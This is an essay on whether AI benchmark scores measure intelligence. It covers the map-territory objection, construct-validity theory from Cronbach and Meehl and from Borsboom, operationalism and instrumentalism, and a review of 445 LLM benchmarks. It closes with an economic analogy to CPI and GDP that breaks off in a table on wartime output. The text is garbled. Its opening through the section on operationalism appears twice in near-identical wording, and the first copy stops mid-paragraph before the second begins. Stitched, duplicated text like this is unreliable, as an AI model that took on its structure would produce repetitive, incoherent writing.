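# Do AI benchmark scores measure intelligence? The map-territory objection

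## What does the map-territory objection claim?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task or question is called an item, and a system's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers follow them to see how fast the field is moving. Regulators have begun to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in classifying general-purpose models as systemic risks. Many readers also treat a score as an amount of intelligence, and conclude that a model that scores 80% must be more intelligent than one that scores 60%.

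People who raise the map-territory objection reject that last step. They argue that it confuses a representation with the thing represented, because scores may rise and fall with general ability without measuring it. Defenders of benchmarks have serious replies, including that every measurement is a map of something and that a good map is worth having.

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. Eriksson and colleagues explain that a bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod, and surveyors used it as a reference point for measuring heights. AI benchmarks also give people a common point for comparisons, but people disagree about what exactly they compare.

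### Items, scores and constructs

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school maths word problems. An item of this type might ask how many rolls a baker sells in a day if she sells 14 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Scoring is by exact match, so only a final answer of 42 earns credit. A model can therefore get zero for correct reasoning with a slip in the last sum, or full credit for reproducing an answer from its training data.

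*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's task and metric from the phenomenon it is meant to measure. For GSM8K, the task is answering the questions, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning the unobserved property that a test's makers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that property. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives an everyday example of poor construct validity. LinkedIn tells people who solve its puzzles quickly that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The recorded times may be accurate, but they are poor evidence of who is smarter.

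Several narrower terms are used alongside construct validity. Predictive validity is how well scores predict a result outside the test, such as a pupil's later marks in physics. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less. If a maths benchmark correlated as strongly with a spelling test as with another maths benchmark, there would be reason to doubt that it measured mathematical ability. Content validity is how fairly a test's items sample everything the construct covers.

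### Korzybski's map, including the half that people forget

The objection takes its slogan from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who founded General Semantics, a school of thought about language. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), he wrote that "a map is not the territory it represents," and added in the same sentence that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

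He used "structure" to mean relations, and his example was the order of three cities. A traveller going east reaches Paris, then Dresden, then Warsaw. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw has the wrong structure and will send the traveller the wrong way. A map with the cities in the right order works, even though it is small, flat and made of paper.

People then stopped quoting the second half of Korzybski's sentence. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay from Mapping as Process by a map scholar who transcribes the original passages, traces this to S. I. Hayakawa's popular account of 1939. Hayakawa kept the point that maps are not territories, added that no map shows everything, and left out Korzybski's point about similarity of structure. Later writers quoted Hayakawa's version but attributed it to Korzybski.

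The main question for benchmarks is whether relations among scores match relations among abilities. If one model outscores another, we need to know whether it is more able, and whether it remains so on work outside the test. GDP and inflation figures raise the same kind of question about economies. Nobody seriously disputes that a score is distinct from intelligence, just as a thermometer reading is distinct from heat. The slogan "the map is not the territory" can't settle whether a benchmark is accurate, because it is equally true of good maps and bad ones.

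### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A score records how often a system's answers satisfied a scoring rule, on tasks that somebody chose and under conditions that somebody set.
2. General intelligence, on most definitions, concerns tasks that nobody chose in advance.
3. So the step from a score to general intelligence is an inference, and it needs evidence that success on the chosen tasks carries over to the others.
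4. The usual evidence is correlation: among existing models, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
5. A correlation among existing models can have a cause other than general intelligence, and it can break.
6. Therefore correlation alone does not entitle anyone to read a score as an amount of general intelligence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. The conditions include the required answer format and the harness, which is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. Bean and Hafner's essay mentions models that are bad at producing JSON, a data format common in benchmarks. Such a model can seem incapable of many kinds of tasks when its actual problem is JSON syntax.

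Premise 2 is older than computers. The article *Can Intelligence Be Measured?* reports a definition from early psychology on which intelligence is the capacity to adapt quickly and effectively to any situation that may suddenly arise. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) used that idea to attack the intelligence tests of his day. He wrote that a tester cannot put each child through the countless situations of a home, a farm, an office or politics, so the tester guesses which abstract abilities those situations require and invents puzzles to match. One puzzle in the Stanford-Binet test asked twelve-year-olds to define at least three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. Under the scoring rules, "to be sorry for some one" was a correct definition of pity but "mercy" was not, and "It's what you get when you go to court" was a correct definition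 of justice but "to be honest" was not.

Premise 2 does not establish much by itself, because we can learn about a whole set from a selection. A pollster who chooses a thousand voters learns something about the millions left out, and can generalise because there is a list of voters to draw from. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the equivalent for tests: the maker defines a universe of items and samples systematically within it. Somebody could write down that universe for grade-school arithmetic, but nobody has done so for "any situation that may suddenly arise", which is why premise 3 has force.

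Premises 4 and 5 are the main empirical premises. Benchmark scores correlate with one another, and statisticians can summarise much of that correlation with a single dimension, the general factor. Whether that dimension should be called intelligence is a separate question. One well-known way a correlation can break is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it tracked once people aim at it.

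People draw conclusions of quite different strength from these six steps, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The mildest version of the objection is that benchmark scores measure intelligence imperfectly. The steps of the argument easily support this, but bathroom scales are imperfect too. This is a reason to ask how large the errors are and whether they tend to make scores too high or too low, but not a reason to stop using benchmarks.

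A stronger conclusion is that scores measure something other than intelligence, such as familiarity with exam questions. The six steps are compatible with this conclusion but don't establish it. To establish it, a critic has to identify what the scores measure and show that they track it rather than intelligence when the two diverge.

The strongest conclusion is that there is no single quantity to measure. On this view, asking how intelligent a model is resembles asking for one number for a person's health, when the condition of their lungs, knees and eyesight can vary independently. Steps 1 to 6 do not imply this conclusion, which would need evidence about how abilities are related. Lippmann leaned towards it when he contrasted intelligence with length and weight, which people had learned to isolate, but he did not assert it. He wrote that the puzzles might test intelligence, an aspect of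 it, or neither, and that nobody knew which.

### Correlating is not the same as measuring

Across a primary school, children's shoe size predicts their reading skill without measuring it. Both increase with age, so a visitor who knew only the shoe sizes could guess fairly well which children read better. But larger shoes would not improve anyone's reading, and the correlation would almost disappear within one class of eight-year-olds.

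AI models also have something like an age. Newer ones tend to be built with more computing power, training text and tuning than older ones, and any of these could raise many scores together. The scores may rise because the models have more general ability or because they remember more exam material. Correlations between benchmarks could look much the same in either case, so critics do not accept them as proof of general ability.

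People also misread the size of a correlation. If a benchmark correlated at 0.9 with a perfect measure of general ability, which is very high for any test, the two would share 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of their variance. The score would leave 19% of the variance in ability unexplained. Models with the same score would still differ in ability, with a standard deviation √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the whole group. If ability and score were jointly normally distributed, the benchmark would put a randomly chosen pair of models in the wrong order about one time in seven. For two models with nearly equal scores, it would be wrong almost half the time.

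Whether a score measures a trait depends on why the two are correlated, not on how strongly. An inaccurate thermometer may correlate with temperature at only 0.8 and still measure it, while shoe size might correlate with reading ability at 0.9 in some school without measuring it. Cronbach and Meehl give an example of a correlation that is too high. Makers of intelligence tests for children first select items partly because older children do better on them. Yet an item that correlated .95 with age among elementary-school pupils would be suspect, because children of the same age differ in intelligence and the item would hardly register those differences.

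### What makes a test valid?

So what does "measuring" require, over and above correlation? Psychologists have given two main answers, and the map-territory objection comes out differently under each.

Cronbach and Meehl held that validity lies in a nomological network, a set of laws that tie the construct to observable results and to other constructs. Their illustration is an imaginary test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if a researcher uses X only to predict sweating. Once the researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered, such as that X measures academic ambition. In further data, X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career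 aims. The last two results count against the ambition explanation. No single correlation proves that X measures proneness to anxiety, but together they make the claim reasonable, provided that current theory about anxiety can account for the pattern.

On this account, a test can become more reliable than the standard people first checked it against. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. The readings then proved more consistent than the sense of touch. Samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the gas laws came out almost linear. A theory of moving particles eventually explained why. Physicists now speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, though no instrument works on both, because theory connects them. AI benchmarks could in principle develop in a similar way, starting as rough proxies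 for what people call intelligence and becoming better guides than the intuitions they started from.

Cronbach and Meehl attach conditions, though, and two of them matter here. The first is that predictions of very different kinds support a test more than many predictions of similar behaviour. Agreement among ten exam-style benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between one such benchmark and something unlike an exam. The second is that the people who use a construct must accept roughly the same network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hostility that people keep to themselves, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it has failed. This problem is severe for "intelligence" in AI.

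Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree with the network view in *The Concept of Validity*. They think a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition doesn't include correlations with other attributes, and they want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores. By this definition, shoe size is not a valid test of reading skill because, although reading skill exists, reading better does not make a child's feet grow.

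*The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) describes how a measuring device can fail to meet these two conditions. Sometimes the trait surely exists, but it is doubtful whether changes in it cause changes in the device's readings. Sometimes it is unclear whether the trait exists at all, and if it doesn't, no device can measure it. These cases correspond to the two stronger conclusions of the map-territory argument. The causal condition fails if "scores measure something else", and the existence condition fails if "there is no single quantity". Scores can be imperfect even when both conditions hold, because other causes, such as trouble with JSON, can also affect them.

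The causal definition gives the objection its sharpest form, but it is hard for either side to apply because nobody can observe a model's intelligence directly and check whether the scores respond to it. In practice, a researcher who wants to show causation will rely on much the same evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommend, plus whatever can be learned about how a model reaches its answers. It seems best to treat the network as evidence for the causal claim. Borsboom and colleagues would still insist, rightly, that a set of correlations is not the same as that claim.

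### Two ways to refuse the question

Some defenders of test scores deny that intelligence is a territory separate from the scores that map it. The psychologist Edwin Boring summed up this position in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." Philosophers call the general view operationalism, which holds that a concept means only the procedure for measuring it. If operationalism is right, the objection fails, because the score and the thing scored are the same by definition.

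Boring qualified his motto. He called the definition narrow and offered it only as a starting point until observation allowed a wider one. He also wished that psychologists had picked a technical term instead of a loaded word, and complained about people who forgot the restriction. Psychologists had found that test scores stopped rising at around age fourteen and reported that the average adult had a "mental age" of fourteen. This alarmed the public, who took "mental" to cover the whole mind. Yet the army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and no one doubted the surgeons' value.

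That history shows the drawback of operationalism. A defender can define intelligence as the score on some benchmark, and then nobody can say that the benchmark mismeasures it, but the word loses everything else people wanted it for. High "intelligence" in this sense no longer implies that a model will cope with a new job. Strictly, each new benchmark also defines a new property, so the claim that two benchmarks measure the same thing needs support. Boring supported it by pointing to a common factor among the tests, but that already treated intelligence as something that lay behind any one of them. Cronbach and Meehl make the same complaint about hunger. A scientist can define hunger as hours since the last meal, but one who cares about the body's need for food will notice that an animal that has been running needs more than a rested one that last ate at the same time.

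The other reply, instrumentalism, is more modest and I would say stronger.

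## What does the map-territory objection claim?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task is called an item, and a system's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is moving. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act uses them to help classify general-purpose models as systemic risks. Many readers also treat a score as an amount of intelligence, and so conclude that a model scoring 80% must be more intelligent than one scoring 60%.

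People who raise the map-territory objection reject that last step because they think it confuses a representation with the thing represented. They argue that scores may rise and fall with general ability without measuring it. One of the serious replies from defenders of benchmarks is that every measurement is a map of something, and a good map is worth having.

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. Eriksson and colleagues explain that a bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod. Surveyors used the groove as a reference point for measuring heights. AI benchmarks also give people a common point for comparisons, but people disagree about what exactly the benchmarks compare.

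### Items, scores and constructs

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school maths word problems. A problem of this type might ask how many rolls a baker sells in a day if she sells 14 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Scoring is by exact match, so a final answer of 42 earns the point and any other answer earns nothing. A model therefore gets no credit if it reasons correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake in the last step, and full credit if it reproduces a memorised answer from its training data.

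*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark's task and metric from the phenomenon it is meant to measure. In GSM8K, the task is answering the questions, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists would call that phenomenon a construct, the unobserved property that a test's makers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test does measure it. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay by some of the same researchers (Bean, Hafner and colleagues), gives an everyday example of low construct validity. LinkedIn tells people who solve its puzzles quickly that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The recorded times may be perfectly accurate, but they are poor evidence of who is smarter.

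Several narrower terms are used alongside construct validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a result outside the test, such as a pupil's later marks in physics. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less. If a maths benchmark correlated as closely with a spelling test as with another maths benchmark, there would be reason to doubt that it measured mathematical ability. Content validity is the degree to which the test items fairly sample everything the construct covers.

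### Korzybski's map, including the half that people forget

The slogan behind the objection comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who founded General Semantics, a school of thought about language. "A map is not the territory it represents," he wrote in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He added in the same sentence that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

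He used "structure" to mean relations, such as the order of three cities. A traveller going east reaches Paris, then Dresden, then Warsaw. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw has the wrong structure and will send the traveller the wrong way. A map with the right order works even though it is only a small, flat piece of paper.

Writers then stopped quoting the second half of the sentence. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a Mapping as Process essay by a map scholar who transcribes the original passages, traces the omission to S. I. Hayakawa's popular 1939 account. Hayakawa kept the point that maps are not territories, added that no map shows everything, and left out similarity of structure. Later writers attributed Hayakawa's version to Korzybski.

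For benchmarks, the important question is whether relations among scores match relations among abilities. If one model outscores another, is it more capable, and does it remain so on work outside the test? GDP and inflation figures raise the same kind of question about economies. No one seriously disputes that a score is different from intelligence, just as a thermometer reading is different from heat. The slogan "the map is not the territory" is true of both good and bad maps, so it cannot by itself settle whether scores match abilities.

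### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A score records how often a system's answers satisfied a scoring rule, on tasks that somebody chose and under conditions that somebody set.
2. General intelligence, on most definitions, concerns tasks that nobody chose in advance.
3. So the step from a score to general intelligence is an inference, and it needs evidence that success on the chosen tasks carries over to the others.
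4. The usual evidence is correlation: among existing models, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
5. A correlation among existing models can have a cause other than general intelligence, and it can break.
6. Therefore correlation alone does not entitle anyone to read a score as an amount of general intelligence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. The conditions include the required answer format and the harness, which is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. Bean and Hafner's essay mentions models that are bad at producing JSON, a data format common in benchmarks. Such a model can look incapable of many tasks when its actual problem is JSON syntax.

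Premise 2 is older than computers. *Can Intelligence Be Measured?* reports a definition from psychology of intelligence as the capacity to adapt quickly and effectively to any situation that may suddenly arise. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) used a similar idea to attack the intelligence tests of his day. He wrote that a tester cannot put each child through the countless situations of a home, a farm, an office or politics, so the tester guesses which abstract abilities those situations call for and invents puzzles to match. One puzzle in the Stanford-Binet test asked twelve-year-olds to define three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. For pity, "to be sorry for some one" was marked right and "mercy" wrong. For justice, "It's what you get when you go to court" was right and "to be honest" was wrong.

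Premise 2 does little to support the objection by itself, because a selection of tasks can still tell us something about the tasks left out. A pollster chooses a thousand voters and learns something about the millions not chosen. The pollster can generalise because there is a list of voters to draw from. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), describes the equivalent for tests, in which the maker defines a universe of items and samples systematically within it. Somebody could write down that universe for grade-school arithmetic, but premise 3 is persuasive because nobody has done so for "any situation that may suddenly arise".

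Premises 4 and 5 are the main empirical claims. Statisticians can summarise much of the correlation among benchmarks with a single dimension, the general factor, but whether that dimension should be called intelligence is a separate question. Goodhart's law describes one well-known kind of breaking, in which a measure tends to lose its link to what it tracked once people aim at it.

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from these six steps, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

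The mildest conclusion is that benchmark scores measure intelligence imperfectly. The argument's steps easily support this, but bathroom scales also measure weight imperfectly. We can keep using benchmarks despite their imperfection, but should ask how large the errors are and whether they tend to make scores too high or too low.

A stronger conclusion is that scores measure something other than intelligence, such as familiarity with exam questions. The six steps are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. To establish it, a critic must name what the scores measure and show that they track it, rather than intelligence, when the two differ.

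The strongest conclusion is that there is no single quantity to measure. On this view, asking how intelligent a model is resembles asking for a single measure of a person's health, when lungs, knees and eyesight can vary independently. Steps 1 to 6 do not imply this conclusion. It is a claim about how abilities relate to one another, and it would need evidence about those abilities. Lippmann leaned towards it when he contrasted intelligence with length and weight, which people had learned to isolate, but he did not assert it. He wrote that the puzzles might test intelligence, an aspect of it, or neither, and that nobody knew which.

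### Correlating is not the same as measuring

Across a primary school, children's shoe size correlates with their reading skill because both increase with age. Shoe size alone would predict fairly well which children read better, but it does not measure reading skill. Larger shoes would not improve a child's reading, and the correlation would nearly disappear within a single class of eight-year-olds.

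AI models also have something like an age. Newer models tend to have had more computing power, training text and tuning than older ones, and any of these could raise many scores together. They might do so by improving general ability or by adding to the exam material the models remember. Correlations between benchmarks could look much the same in either case, so critics do not accept them as proof of general ability.

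People also misread the size of a correlation. Suppose someone had a perfect measure of general ability, and a benchmark correlated with it at 0.9, which is very high for any test. The score would explain 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the variance in ability, leaving 19% unexplained. Models with the same score would still differ in ability, with a standard deviation √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the whole group. If ability and score followed a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two variables), the benchmark would put a randomly chosen pair of models in the wrong order about one time in seven. For two models with nearly equal scores, the order would be little better than chance.

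Whether a score measures something depends on why the two are correlated, not on how strongly. A cheap thermometer may correlate with temperature at only 0.8 and still measure temperature, though badly. Shoe size might correlate with reading ability at 0.9 in some school, but it would still be a measure of feet. A correlation can even be too high. Makers of children's intelligence tests first select items partly because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl argue that an item correlating 0.95 with age among elementary-school pupils would be suspect. Children of the same age differ in intelligence, and the item would hardly reflect those differences.

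### What makes a test valid?

So what does measuring require, over and above correlation? Psychologists have given two well-known answers, and the map-territory objection comes out differently under each.

Cronbach and Meehl based validity on a nomological network, a set of laws that tie a construct to observable results and to other constructs. They imagined a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if a researcher uses X only to predict sweating, but a researcher who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations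 with class and career aims count against ambition. No single correlation proves that X measures proneness to anxiety, but together they make the claim reasonable, provided that current theory about anxiety can account for the pattern.

On this account, a test can become more reliable than the standard people first checked it against. People trusted early thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. Mercury then proved more consistent than touch. Samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the pressure of a gas changed almost linearly with the reading. A theory of moving particles eventually explained why. Physicists now use quite different procedures to measure the sun and the gas in a room, but they call both results temperature because theory connects them. AI benchmarks could in principle develop in a similar way, starting as rough proxies for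 what people call intelligence and becoming better guides than the intuitions they were based on.

Cronbach and Meehl attach conditions, though, and two of them cause problems for AI benchmarks. First, a test gains more support from successfully predicting very different kinds of behaviour than from predicting similar kinds, so agreement among ten exam-style benchmarks may count for less than agreement between one of them and something unlike an exam. Second, the people who use a construct must accept roughly the same network, a condition that "intelligence" in AI falls far short of meeting. If one researcher means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes hostility that people keep to themselves, the evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test works will convince the first that it has failed.

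In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) think the network view focuses on the wrong thing. They define a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are not part of this definition. They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores. Under this definition, shoe size is not a valid reading test because, although reading skill exists, reading better does not make a child's feet grow.

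McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, describes how a measuring device can fall short of these conditions. Sometimes the trait surely exists, but it is doubtful whether changes in it cause changes in the device's readings. Sometimes it is unclear whether the trait exists at all, and if it does not, no device can measure it. These cases correspond to the two stronger conclusions of the map-territory argument. "Scores measure something else" means that the causal condition fails, and "there is no single quantity" means that the existence condition fails. The weaker conclusion, "scores are imperfect", can be true even when both conditions hold, because other causes, such as trouble with JSON, can also affect the scores.

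The objection is sharpest under the causal definition, but that definition also makes it hard for either side to prove its case. Nobody can measure a model's intelligence directly and check whether its scores change with it. In practice, a researcher who wants to show causation will rely on much the same evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommend, plus whatever can be learned about how a model reaches its answers. It seems best to treat the network as evidence for the causal claim, though Borsboom and colleagues would rightly insist that correlations alone don't amount to that claim.

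### Two ways to refuse the question

Some defenders of test scores deny that intelligence is a territory separate from the scores. The psychologist Edwin Boring summed up this position in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* in 1923: "Intelligence is what the tests test." The general view, called operationalism, is that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. If that is right, the objection fails, because the score and the thing scored are the same by definition.

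Boring qualified his motto. He called the definition narrow, wished psychologists had chosen a technical term instead of a word as loaded as "intelligence", and offered the definition as a starting point until observation allowed a wider one. He also complained about people who forgot how narrow it was. Army psychologists had reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed a public that took "mental" to cover the whole mind. Yet the army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and no one questioned the surgeons' value.

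That episode shows the drawback of operationalism. If a defender defines intelligence as the score on some benchmark, nobody can say that the benchmark mismeasures intelligence, but the word loses most of its usefulness. High "intelligence" in this sense no longer implies that a model will cope with a new job. Strictly, each new benchmark also defines a new property, so the claim that two benchmarks measure the same thing needs support. Boring offered some for the tests of his day by pointing to a common factor among them, but he was then already treating intelligence as something behind any one test. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar complaint about hunger. A scientist can define it as hours since the last meal, but that definition misses the body's need for food, which is greater in an animal that has been running.

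Instrumentalism is a more modest reply, and probably a better one. It holds that a score that predicts well enough needs no further defence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. They quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation". Applied to AI, the reply is that a company choosing a model wants to know which one will do the work, and doesn't need to settle what intelligence is.

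Cronbach and Meehl argue that a counsellor must often forecast behaviour in circumstances for which no one knows the correlation, and then needs some idea of what the test measures. In the school example, shoe size predicts reading as long as the children are of mixed ages, and an instrumentalist can reasonably use it. But the prediction fails if the visitor looks at a single class, where the children are about the same age, or if the head teacher hands out larger shoes. Only someone who knew why shoe size and reading were correlated would have expected this.

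An instrumentalist can reply that researchers should then check the prediction in the new situation too. That is sound advice, but it limits the defence to situations where someone has checked. It also doesn't justify using the word "intelligence". A consistent instrumentalist would say only that models with this score have completed a certain share of jobs of this kind.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

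Any account of validity requires someone to do the validating, and Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) do it. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language processing from 2020 to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts recorded how it defined its construct, where the items came from, how the scoring worked and what it claimed.

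Definitions were the first weak point. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In total, about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of "mathematical ability". A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a product, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. A test cannot be valid for "mathematical ability" until its maker has said which of these it is meant to assess.

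Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied solely on convenience sampling, which means using datasets that were readily available, and another 27.0% used it for some of their items. Bean and colleagues illustrate the harm with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions would not predict how a model does with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

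Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest give readers no help in judging whether one model's two-point lead over another is luck. Slightly more than half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, but the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured users' intentions.

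Branford and Kraft conclude from findings like these that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. That goes too far, because a benchmark whose makers never defended its validity may still rank models correctly. The review does support premise 3 of the map-territory argument, that the step from score to construct needs evidence, and it shows that nearly half of the papers gave none.

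The percentages are also less exact than they look. For the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement corrected for chance was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. Psychology, which invented these standards, has not lived up to them either. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers test it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

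In their review, Bean and colleagues call GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they note that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals are in the training data. They worry more about treating scores on "maths problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". The benchmark's makers said that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, so a wrong answer might mean that a model misread the question or that it could not do the maths. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

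## What do inflation and GDP figures show about the same mistake?

Economists have argued about their own numbers in similar terms since the 1930s. *The Measurement Is Not the Thing*, an essay on the economics website Econlib, makes much the same complaint about economic statistics that critics make about benchmarks. Its two examples are people mistaking the consumer price index (CPI) for inflation and gross domestic product (GDP) for economic growth. The comparison is useful because economists have documented what their numbers cover far more carefully than most benchmark makers have, but it needs checking because some of the essay's history is questionable.

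### One price can move the whole index

A statistics office builds a consumer price index from a basket, which is a list of things households buy. Each item gets a weight, usually its share of household spending. The office collects prices at regular intervals, divides each one by the item's price in a base period, and averages these ratios using the weights. Multiplying by 100 gives the index, so a reading of 102 means the basket costs 2% more than in the base period.

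Suppose petrol has a weight of 4% in a price index, and its price rises by 50% while all other prices stay the same. The index rises from 100 to 102, because 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.02. It would also rise to 102 if every price rose by 2%. Econlib gives its own petrol example and argues that no economist would call it inflation, because inflation is a general rise in prices and only one price has risen.

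The index is still correct, because a household that buys the basket does need 2% more money. The mistake is to conclude from it that prices in general are rising. Anyone can check whether they are in the separate prices that statistics offices publish.

Averages of benchmark scores have the same weakness. If a leaderboard weights 25 tests equally, a model's average rises by two points whether it climbs from 40% to 90% on one test and stays the same on the other 24, or improves by two points on all 25. Only the second pattern looks like a gain in general ability, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell which one happened.

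### What GDP adds up, and what Kuznets warned about

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting, so a loaf counts when a shopper buys it, but the flour in it does not count again. One way to calculate GDP from spending is to add consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports. Prices act as the weights in GDP, like the weights in the CPI, so a $30,000 car adds as much as ten thousand $3 loaves.

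Econlib's essay describes GDP more loosely, as the sum of "new" consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and concludes that GDP must rise if any of them changes. But any of them can fall, and even a rise in one may leave GDP unchanged. If someone orders a $500 phone from abroad, consumption and imports both rise by $500, and GDP stays the same because the formula subtracts imports. The essay also calls GDP a measure of growth. Strictly, GDP is an amount of output, and growth is the rate at which that amount rises after adjusting for price changes.

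GDP leaves out much of what people do for one another. Harford (2025), in *Elon Musk is wrong about GDP*, points out that paying someone to cook, clean and look after the children adds to GDP, while doing the same work unpaid at home does not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains in *A new measure of wealth and growth in a digital economy* that accidents and pollution can raise GDP because people spend money on repairs and cleaning up.

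Simon Kuznets, who drew up the early official accounts of the US economy, chose many such gaps himself. During the Depression, the Senate asked for estimates of national income, a measure similar to GDP. In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) reported that the income paid out to individuals had fallen by 40% in three years. Among other things, he left out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which he put at about $2.7 billion for 1930. He needed a price index to work out the fall in purchasing power, and the best one available covered only urban wage earners, with weights from a fifteen-year-old survey. Using it, he thought purchasing power might have fallen by 25%.

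PRIME's *Origins of National Income* reprints warnings from Kuznets's full report to the Senate. He wrote that a definite number often gives a misleading impression of "a precision and simplicity in the outlines of the object measured". Users read their own notions of productivity or welfare into the figures, whatever the estimator had assumed. They inferred that a 30% fall in national income meant a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income of another was twice as well off. In his best-known sentence, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still quotes, he wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income. Calling a model that scores 80% twice as intelligent as one that scores 40% is a very similar mistake.

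### Were Americans worse off in the war?

Econlib supports its argument about GDP with two historical cases. US GDP soared during the Second World War because of government spending, while people were, by many measures, worse off than in the Depression. Soviet GDP seemed to be catching up with America's until the Soviet collapse revealed that living standards had barely changed since the tsars.

The economic historian Robert Higgs made a much more careful version of the first argument in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992). The paper compares several estimates of real gross national product (GNP), which is nearly the same as GDP. The estimates differ largely in how they treat military spending.

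| Estimate of real output (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 version | 126.9 | 192.7 | 153.1 |
| Kuznets, revised: leaves out troops' pay and upkeep, and corrects for overpriced war goods | 121.8 | 135.8 | 151.0 |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept: counts military spending only where it adds to capital | 121.7 | 122.1 | 146.5 |
| Higgs: leaves out all military spending | 119.4 | 105.4 | 144.8 |

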